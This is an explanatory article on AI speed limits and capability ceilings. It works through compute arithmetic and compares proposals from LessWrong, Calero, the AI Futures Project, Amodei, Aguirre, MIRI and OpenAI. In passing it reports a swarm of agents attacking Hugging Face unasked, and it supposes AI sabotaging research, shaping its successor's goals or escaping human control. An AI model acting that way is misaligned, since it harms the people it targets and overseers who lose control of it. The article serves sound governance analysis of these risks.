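# Speed Limits and Capability Ceilings for AI: Two Ways to Restrain Progress

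## What is the difference between a speed limit and a ceiling?

A speed limit on artificial intelligence (AI) caps how much some measure of AI may rise in a given period, or how soon one step may follow another. A ceiling caps the level that the measure may reach, however long it takes to get there. Either rule could come from a government, a treaty or an agreement among developers. Both apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

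### Compute and orders of magnitude

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts on data until the model predicts well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the FLOP count to the distance a car travels. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report to the government.

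Growth this large is easier to describe on a logarithmic scale. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a rise of r OOM multiplies a quantity by 10^r. A rise of 0.3 OOM is about a doubling, and 0.2 OOM is a gain of 58 percent. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

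More compute reduces a model's loss, the error in its predictions, along fairly smooth curves called scaling laws. Capability, the ability to do useful or dangerous things, rises too, but less predictably. Developers also get more from each operation through better model designs, training methods and data. This second source of progress is called algorithmic efficiency, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* traces much of it to better data.

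### Why anyone wants a restraint

The case for a restraint is mostly about time. Testing a new model, monitoring its use, fixing what goes wrong and passing a law take months or years, and the models improve in the meantime. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that Congress can take several years to act and judged that early policy measures ran at least a year behind the technology.

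AI that helps to build AI may shorten the time further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces better systems that add to it again. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each extra unit of research effort yields as the easy discoveries run out. Progress keeps the same pace if these returns equal 1 and accelerates if they are higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from earlier work based on historical data. If AI took over all the research and the returns stayed that high, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

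That condition is far from certain. A shortage of compute for experiments, a shortage of data, tasks that resist automation and training runs that last for months could each slow the loop, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They also worry about a mismatch that could arise without the extreme case. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. The options they present to policymakers include limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period, which are speed limits. They also warn that such powers could delay benefits and that a government might slow every company except a favourite. Similar concerns led 1,386 employees of frontier companies to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks for the tools to "buy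 time".

However, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra months help only if safety research turns them into protection, and that nobody has measured how productive such research is. He also separates the danger of each month a model operates from the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Going slower adds months of the first danger and does not change the second, so the benefit has to come from what people learn during the extra time.

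### The rules in symbols

Let x(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the measured quantity at time t, so that one unit of x is one order of magnitude (OOM). For training compute, x(t) measures the largest training run to date. It rises in steps because developers finish models one at a time.

A ceiling requires, at every date t,

x(t) ≤ C

where C is the highest permitted level. A speed limit requires, at every date t,

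x(t + Δ) − x(t) ≤ rΔ

where Δ is the length of the period over which the regulator compares levels and r is the permitted rate, for instance in OOM a year.

Under a ceiling with C = 27, nobody may ever train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. Under a speed limit with r = 0.2 and Δ of one year, nobody may train a model with more than 1.58 times the compute of the largest model that existed a year earlier, which permits a hundredfold rise over ten years. A speed limit alone never halts progress, while a ceiling has no effect until a developer comes close to it.

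The choice of Δ affects how large a single jump can be. With a one-year period, a developer can use the whole year's allowance in one jump and then stop. A one-month period would allow steps of only about 4 percent, far smaller than the usual jump from one model generation to the next.

A third form of rule uses steps with waiting periods. Each step may raise x by at most s, and at least a time W must pass before the next step begins. The average speed then cannot exceed s/W, so steps of 0.1 OOM with six-month waits allow at most 0.2 OOM a year. This is a speed limit applied in steps, and the pauses give inspectors time to examine each model. The wait can also fall between finishing a model and using it, whether for customers or for further AI research. Without a cap on step size, a waiting period limits how often developers take steps but not how large those steps are, and a company that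 has to wait a year has a reason to make its next step large.

Speed limits and ceilings both differ from the compute thresholds already in law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer may still train it, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that may need regulators' scrutiny.

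### Fixed path and rolling base

The speed-limit formula compares today's level with an earlier one, and a rule-maker has to decide what happens if the earlier level was itself too high. On a rolling base, the regulator counts from the level last reached, permitted or not. On a fixed path, the regulator counts from the level on the day the rule began:

x(t) ≤ x(0) + rt

The right-hand side can be calculated on the first day for every future date, and each value is the ceiling for that date. A speed limit on a fixed path is therefore a schedule of rising ceilings, and if r is zero, it is an ordinary ceiling. With a rolling base, the ceilings can't be calculated in advance, because next year's permitted level depends on what developers do this year.

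Suppose the largest model to date took 10^27 FLOP to train, so x(0) = 27, and the limit is 0.2 OOM a year. In the first year, a developer overshoots and raises the level by 0.5 OOM. After that, it raises the level as much as the rule allows.

| End of year | Level permitted on the fixed path | Level reached on the fixed path | Level reached on a rolling base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
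| 1 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 27.4 | 27.5 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.9 |

On the fixed path, the developer cannot scale up in its second year. It is already 0.1 OOM above that year's limit and cannot untrain a model, so it has to wait for the schedule to catch up, and it may add only 0.1 OOM in the third year. On a rolling base, it can still add 0.2 OOM each year. By the end of the third year its largest model may use about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, twice what the fixed path permits, and the gap of 0.3 OOM never closes. Under a flat ceiling of 10^27.6 FLOP, the first-year leap would break no rule, but the developer could only ever add another 0.1 OOM.

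The fixed path can also be the more lenient version. A developer that trains nothing larger for three years and then scales up by 0.6 OOM at once complies with the fixed path, which lets developers save up unused allowance. The same jump breaches a limit with a rolling base and yearly comparisons, because unused allowance lapses. The two versions have the same effect only on a developer that neither overshoots nor falls behind.

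### Effective compute

All of this leaves open what x should measure. A rule on training compute misses progress that comes from better methods, which is why many analysts prefer a combined quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If new methods make training four times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Effective compute is always measured relative to some reference. Heim and Koessler stress that researchers have not agreed on which performance metric to use or when in a model's life to measure performance.

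Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log E = log T + log A, with E for effective compute, T for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. Writing this down for two dates a year apart and subtracting gives the rule for growth:

growth of E = growth of T + growth of A (all in OOM a year)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude, or OOM). Its best guess for software progress is about tenfold a year (1 OOM), with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold (0.3 to 1.7 OOM). Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year (1.7 OOM). Even if the training figure were exact, the software interval alone would give a range from tenfold to 250-fold.

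A rule's effect depends heavily on which term it covers. If a rule limits the growth of training compute to 0.2 OOM a year while software continues to improve by 1 OOM a year, effective compute still grows sixteenfold a year. If it instead limits the growth of effective compute to 0.2 OOM a year, with the same software progress, training compute would have to fall by 0.8 OOM a year, to about a sixth of the previous year's level.

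The identity holds by definition, but its two terms are not independent. *The least understood driver* cites an experiment in which a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the gain credited to software therefore appears only as training runs grow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a related assumption, that algorithmic progress speeds up as researchers use more compute for experiments. If either is right, a cap on compute would also slow software progress, and the sixteenfold figure is too high by an unknown amount. Automated research could have the opposite effect. The median guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is that effective compute would grow a millionfold (6 OOM) in the first year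 after AI fully automates the research at a company that goes as fast as it can.

### What a rule could measure, and how to judge it

Training compute is the easiest target to measure. Developers can estimate it before a run starts, and the firms that rent out the chips can help verify it. But a cap on single training runs does not restrict most research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D in 2025, and most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule could instead limit research compute, either in total or as a share of a company's total compute.

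A speed limit could also target measured capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, has risen at the frontier by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the limit used this index, x would be the score and r a number of points a year. The drawback is that a model can't be scored until it exists. Another option is to limit the time between model generations, which requires no measure of size or skill. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a version that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It also lists assessed risk as a possible target, which is closest to what people fear but hardest to quantify.

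The designs can be compared on three tests. Error tolerance is how far the outcome drifts from the intended one when the measurement is wrong by a given amount, and whether that drift stays constant or grows from year to year. Enforceability covers what an inspector would have to see, how early, and how easily a developer could get around the rule. Gan's comparison of pacing rules shows how much the information an inspector needs can vary. Enforcing a lag on research models requires knowing which model the researchers use, while enforcing a cap on monthly risk requires knowing the risk itself, which outside assessors can only estimate.

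The remaining test, oversight in step, is whether the people who test, monitor and regulate AI are ready for a level of capability by the time it arrives. The two rules fix different things here, much as Gan finds that each pacing rule fixes one outcome and lets another absorb the uncertainty. A speed limit on a fixed path fixes the earliest date. If developers comply, a level L cannot arrive sooner than (L − x(0))/r years after the start, so at 0.2 OOM a year a tenfold rise takes at least five years. A ceiling fixes the highest level overseers must be ready for, but not how soon developers will get there or how large an overhang will have built up behind it. *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean the gain that leading developers could make quickly if someone allowed it.

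## What speed limits have been proposed?

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, appears to contain the first numerical speed limit for AI. The post proposed that humanity keep the growth of AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 58 percent, from 2020 until 2050, which would let the largest run double every 18 months. In 2023, training runs were growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, enough for a 100,000-fold rise in ten years. The cap would have spread the same rise over 25 years.

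The author took the figure from the researcher Jaime Sevilla and the idea from climate policy, where governments and campaigners had rallied around a 2°C limit on warming. People can support a shared number for different reasons and through different policies, so the author deliberately offered no official justification or enforcement scheme. The post does give some arguments for going this slowly. Training runs grew by about 0.2 OOM a year before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in large neural networks. The author also thought that an economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little benefit.

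### Why GPT-4 would have waited until 2029

The target is a fixed path. Its author started from 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2022, so the highest permitted level in year Y is

log10(FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 25.45, which is 1.45 above the starting level. At 0.2 a year, the permitted level takes about 7.2 years to rise that far. The post gives 29 March 2029 as the date when a training run of that size would be permitted. The exact day means little, because an error of a factor of two in the GPT-4 estimate would move it by a year and a half. On the same schedule, 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, becomes permissible in 2027, and 10^26 FLOP in 2032.

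Since GPT-4 already existed, the target amounted to a six-year ban on anything larger, as the author acknowledged. One commenter objected that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The author had chosen the early starting date on purpose, because if the path began on the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks. A path that started from GPT-4 itself would permit training runs about sixteen times larger at every later date. The author also pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation regime had worked although it let some countries keep their weapons. The commenter replied that those countries could threaten anyone who refused, while OpenAI cannot use GPT-4 to enforce a monopoly.

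### What the target would allow today

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, so the cap would hold it to less than a third of its current growth rate. If the cap covered only training compute, software progress would continue, and effective compute would still grow by about 1.2 OOM a year, against 1.7 without the cap. Developers would need about fourteen years to make the progress they would otherwise make in ten. Effective compute would rise about 250-fold in two years, more than the 100-fold rise intended for a decade. Epoch AI's interval for software progress is wide, so effective compute could grow anywhere from threefold to eightyfold a year under the cap.

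The author's preferred measure, the "effective training footprint", would be much stricter. A model's footprint is all the FLOP used to train it, starting from the first step. A developer that builds on an existing model must add that model's footprint to its own, and the footprint of a system made of several models is the sum of theirs. Like effective compute, the footprint counts a major gain in efficiency as extra FLOP. On this measure, one year of progress at today's pace would use up eight and a half years of the allowance. But only a "major algorithmic innovation" triggers the adjustment, and a long series of small improvements might never count as one. The real limit on effective compute would probably be between 0.2 and 1.2 OOM a year.

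A commenter suggested instead capping the yearly improvement in average scores on a basket of tests. Another participant compared this to how economists measure inflation, but preferred to keep the limit on training compute and adjust it when scores rose too fast. The first commenter later noticed a weakness in the basket, since developers could move into fields it did not yet cover.

### From the employees' letter to draft rules

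Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

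The letter asked for the means to slow down and left the design of a limit to others. Within about a week, the AI Futures Project responded with four tentative options for regulating American companies. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had convinced him of the need to do so. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. The second step included "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He published his first numbers for a speed limit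 in a sequel on 30 November.

Between the two essays, the policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. He sorted the possibilities into three types:

- Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development.
- Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they continue.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time.

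Leicht wants to use all three in sequence. He also warned that politicians alarmed by rapid progress would adopt a crude measure, such as shutting down one or two companies, if nobody had prepared a better one.

The 0.2 OOM target belongs to his third type, but most of the 2026 proposals with numbers are input limits. An input limit slows progress but doesn't set its speed, because a regulator may know exactly how much compute a company uses for research without knowing how much better its next model will be.

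### A cap and a tax on research compute

In June 2026, a month before the employees' letter, Felipe Calero proposed a scheme with several layers in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* He was not sure a slowdown was desirable, and wrote for a government that had already decided it needed one. His main concern was the research that a limit on training runs misses. According to one estimate, for a single company in a single year, final runs take up about a tenth of R&D compute, and better methods come mainly from the rest.

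The first layer is therefore a yearly cap on each company's total R&D compute. The company would count every FLOP, including those used in failed runs. Doubtful cases, such as generating artificial training data, would count whenever the company controls the spending and its research benefits from the output.

A progressive tax would apply below the cap, starting above a threshold that spares small developers and rising as a company approaches the cap. Calero intends the cap for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as AI that escapes human control, where a government wants certainty about the quantity. The tax is for harms that grow more gradually and that society needs time to absorb. Companies could still pay for their most valuable research and would drop the rest. As AI becomes more profitable, they would be willing to pay more, so the tax would restrain them less and less unless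 the government raised it. Calero counts this partly as an advantage, because it releases some of the pressure that builds up behind a fixed limit.

The last layer is a cap on any single training run. Without it, a company could stop experimenting and put its whole R&D compute allowance into one model. If final runs normally use a tenth of R&D compute, that model's run could be ten times the usual size, a jump of 1 OOM. The same increase would take five years under the target of 0.2 OOM a year. The cap on single runs also works sooner, since Calero expects limits on R&D to bring benefits only in the medium to long term.

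Under a constant yearly cap on R&D compute, a company's accumulated research grows by a smaller percentage each year, whereas a growth cap allows a constant percentage increase. After five years of research at the capped level, the next year adds 20 percent to the total, but after ten years it adds only 10 percent. Progress could still speed up if AI made each unit of compute more productive, so Calero wants a government to be able to adjust the limits as evidence comes in.

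He suggests two ways of adjusting the caps. A cap could rise over time at a rate that regulators change as needed. A company could also earn a higher cap by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its work is acceptably safe. The second option would give companies a commercial reason to pay for safety research. He is less keen on letting companies trade their allowances, as some carbon markets do, because a FLOP used for frontier research is more dangerous than one used at a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.

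Calero does not specify the level of the cap or the tax rate. To slow job losses, he also proposes a separate tax on the use of AI that rises with the model's capability. That tax would mostly slow businesses' adoption of AI, and would slow developers' improvements to it only indirectly.

### Shares of a company's compute

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's August options is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. In a more sustainable version, each company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, for outside customers. This work brings in revenue without directly producing a better model. At least another 25 percent would go to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities, including experiments and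 training.

Companies would have to publish their safety research because safety and capabilities research overlap, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. If a company secretly used its safety share to improve its models, it would have to hand the results to its competitors while paying the full cost itself. But a company that wants to keep its best methods secret might run its safety experiments on outdated code, which would make the results less useful. The forecasters therefore suggest starting the share at about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it to 25 percent once the arrangement worked. Companies could keep some code secret with approval from outside auditors.

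Even then, the forecasters expect some leakage. They assume that the safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective research share to 10 percent. A company could also get around the limit by having a customer generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. To prevent this, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on what their customers do.

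In November, two members of the group proposed a simpler rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). From January 2027, a company could use no more than 15 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D. The paper illustrates reallocation with an imaginary company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D and 19 percent to serve customers. When the share that advances capabilities is cut to about 20 percent, the customers' share rises to 51 percent. Each company would log its computing jobs, sort them into categories and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check.

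This rule requires distinguishing safety work from capabilities work, which the August version tried to avoid. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. Customer traffic also counts if the company later trains on it. They admit that many borderline cases remain. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little by itself, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

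Unlike Calero's cap, which limits an absolute amount of compute, both versions limit a share, so a company can do more research whenever it buys more chips. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute to less than a quarter of its old level. But if the imaginary company doubled its total compute every year, it would be back at that level in about two years. To keep research compute flat, regulators would have to lower the permitted share each year as companies grew. In August the forecasters suggested doing this by measuring the capabilities of frontier models and adjusting the shares accordingly.

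### Waiting before a model does research

The AI Futures Project's third option, the nine-month rule, restricts which models can help with research, without limiting compute. Researchers would always work with an older assistant, while the public might have the newer one. The forecasters like this because society would encounter each model before it began to speed up AI research. They also expect the rule to delay when an AI system becomes capable of sabotaging research or shaping its successor's goals to match its own. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have little reason to object, since if they are right, companies would lose little by following the rule.

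*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a shorter version of the same rule. One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Under the rule, as quoted by the mathematician Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days". A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of the essay, the law would cover only frontier companies and would exempt safety work.

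Anthropic itself adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, again exempting alignment, security and safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period. Amodei thinks even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Suppose a new model can help build its successor only after a wait of W days, and building the successor then takes another B days. The two models are then at least W + B days apart, so there can be at most 365/(W + B) such generations in a year. If AI became so good at research that B shrank to almost nothing, the maximum would be about 365/W.

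| Wait before a model may do AI research | Most generations a year if building takes no time | If building takes 30 days | If building takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Nine months | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The first column of results gives the maximum that each rule guarantees. A company could finish more models than this by running several projects in parallel, but it could not make a longer chain in which each model helps to build the next. The other columns show that a wait has little effect while models take months to build and matters more as building speeds up. With 90 days of building, Anthropic's 14-day wait reduces the maximum from 4.1 generations to 3.5, about a seventh. If building took no time, the same wait would limit an otherwise unlimited number of generations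 to 26. A waiting period is therefore better for protecting against a runaway loop than for slowing today's progress.

Anthropic's recent releases illustrate how much these waits differ. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026 and the next two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, 48 days later. A 14-day wait fits within that gap, but a 60-day wait would have delayed the newer models if they had depended on research by Opus 5.5. If releases continued at that pace, Anthropic's researchers would be using a model five or six releases old under the nine-month rule. Release dates are only a rough guide, because companies finish training a model some time before they release it.

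Häggström finds the 14 days almost absurdly inadequate. If six more generations separated the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where humans lost control, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits because he assumes that all research stops during the waits. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model and lose only the extra help the new one could give. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. Amodei rejects that because he thinks authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first and that people can build AI safely.

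The company has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, this one postponement does not limit how soon later models may follow.

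These waits also don't limit how much effective compute can grow with each generation. With a 90-day wait, a company could still complete four generations a year if building took almost no time. If effective compute grew 2.6-fold with each generation, it would grow by about 1.7 OOM over the year, as fast as it does today with no rule. Tenfold growth per generation would give 4 OOM a year. To keep growth within 0.2 OOM a year, regulators would have to combine the 90-day wait with a limit of about 12 percent growth per generation, or about 8 percent with a 60-day wait. Amodei's proposal has no such limit. He relies instead on a separate principle, that a model may cross certain capability thresholds only if its safety has improved to match.

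## What ceilings have been proposed?

People who want a speed limit mostly want time to prepare for more capable AI. People who want a ceiling often also worry that some levels of capability would be dangerous whenever they arrived, at least until humans know far more about controlling AI. The earlier proposed ceilings limit compute, which a regulator can count, while those OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in November 2026 limit capability itself.

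### Aguirre's limits on training and running

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop developers from building smarter-than-human general AI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. He thinks AGI would be dangerous even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what people want, because people cannot control a system they cannot understand or predict. Developers could still build what he calls "Tool AI", which may be very capable as long as it does not have that combination of traits.

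*Keep the Future Human* relies mainly on two hard caps on compute, which its appendixes set at 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training cap is about 36 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. The running cap is the combined speed of about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and a cluster that fast would need 116 days to reach the training cap. Although the running cap is a rate, it is still a ceiling, because it limits how fast a system can work and does not rise over time.

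Aguirre's total for a model includes the compute used for its final training run, for preparing its data, for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model), and for training any other model that supplied data. Suppose a developer trains one model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it to write training data, and then trains a second model on that data with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Each run is under the cap, but the second model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds it. The "effective training footprint" in the 0.2 OOM proposal closes this loophole in much the same way.

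The count leaves out trial models that people trained and then discarded. Most research experiments therefore stay outside the cap.

The US government would first ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, these companies would also have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Models beyond either cap would stay prohibited until countries agreed to lift that cap. Below the caps, the rules would become stricter as a system gained autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AGI that needed less than 10^27 FLOP would not be banned outright, but its developer would need approval before training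 it and, before releasing it, a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm was bounded.

### Lower limits in two draft treaties

Before Aguirre, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap in a 2023 draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. Governments would also draw up emergency response plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty.

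The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for many years that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's limit and about one twenty-eighth of the compute used to train GPT-4. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient algorithms, which would otherwise let developers build increasingly capable models under the same compute limit.

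### Why capability keeps rising under a compute ceiling

A compute ceiling holds down only one of the two factors in effective compute. If the base-10 logarithm of training compute cannot exceed C, then

log E(t) ≤ C + log A(t)

where E is effective compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the day the ceiling began. The first term on the right is fixed, but the second keeps growing. If efficiency triples every year, effective compute can grow by log 3, or about 0.48 OOM, a year. A threefold rise is a cautious assumption, since Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold.

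The table shows the effect on a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. The last two columns show how far the regulator would have to lower the ceiling to hold effective compute at its starting level.

| Years since the ceiling began | Effective compute allowed if efficiency triples yearly | Effective compute allowed if efficiency grows tenfold yearly | Ceiling needed if efficiency triples yearly | Ceiling needed if efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
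|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 10^30 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 10^32 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 10^22 |

A fixed compute ceiling therefore acts as a speed limit on effective compute. It stops growth from larger runs, but effective compute still rises at the pace of software research. Even on the cautious assumption, that pace is more than twice the 0.2 OOM a year proposed on LessWrong. Growth would be slower than the table suggests if software progress depends on larger runs, and faster if AI took over much of the research.

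Aguirre's proposed international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like a proof of safety. On the cautious assumption about algorithmic progress, the agency would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and after five years the limit would be below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. The cuts would hold capability roughly steady but not reduce it, because existing models would remain.

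Better training methods also weaken limits that look very strict. If methods have become three times as efficient each year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 would be equivalent to about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP with GPT-4's methods, more than twice what GPT-4 used. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, though far below GPT-4's training compute, would then permit a better model than GPT-4.

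Recent disclosures from Anthropic point the same way. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released this year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier. That is less than four times GPT-4's compute and less than a tenth of Aguirre's cap. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures, and they cover single training runs, so Aguirre's wider count would give higher totals. Still, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP applied to single runs probably would not have stopped any of these models.

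### OpenAI's ceiling on prediction

One way to stop the leak is to limit the result of training instead of the compute used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, then

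log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

This is the same number as the model's prediction loss. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures the figure on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training data. The first and last columns below follow Pachocki's account, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle columns convert his figures, assuming natural logarithms.

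| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Capabilities at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 (recent models) | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | "Transformative" skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 (one recent model) | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
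| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

Models with slightly different scores can differ greatly in what they can do, and OpenAI did not know beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. The mathematics results came after an upgrade to the model at 0.76, which then answered one old question after another. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the next window will bring and that OpenAI may not be testing for it.

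He prefers this measure because he thinks new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better prediction, no matter how much of the development AI does. Unlike a compute count, the score improves whether a developer uses more chips, better methods or better data. Developers can also watch the loss fall during pretraining, so they could stop a run that was about to cross a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

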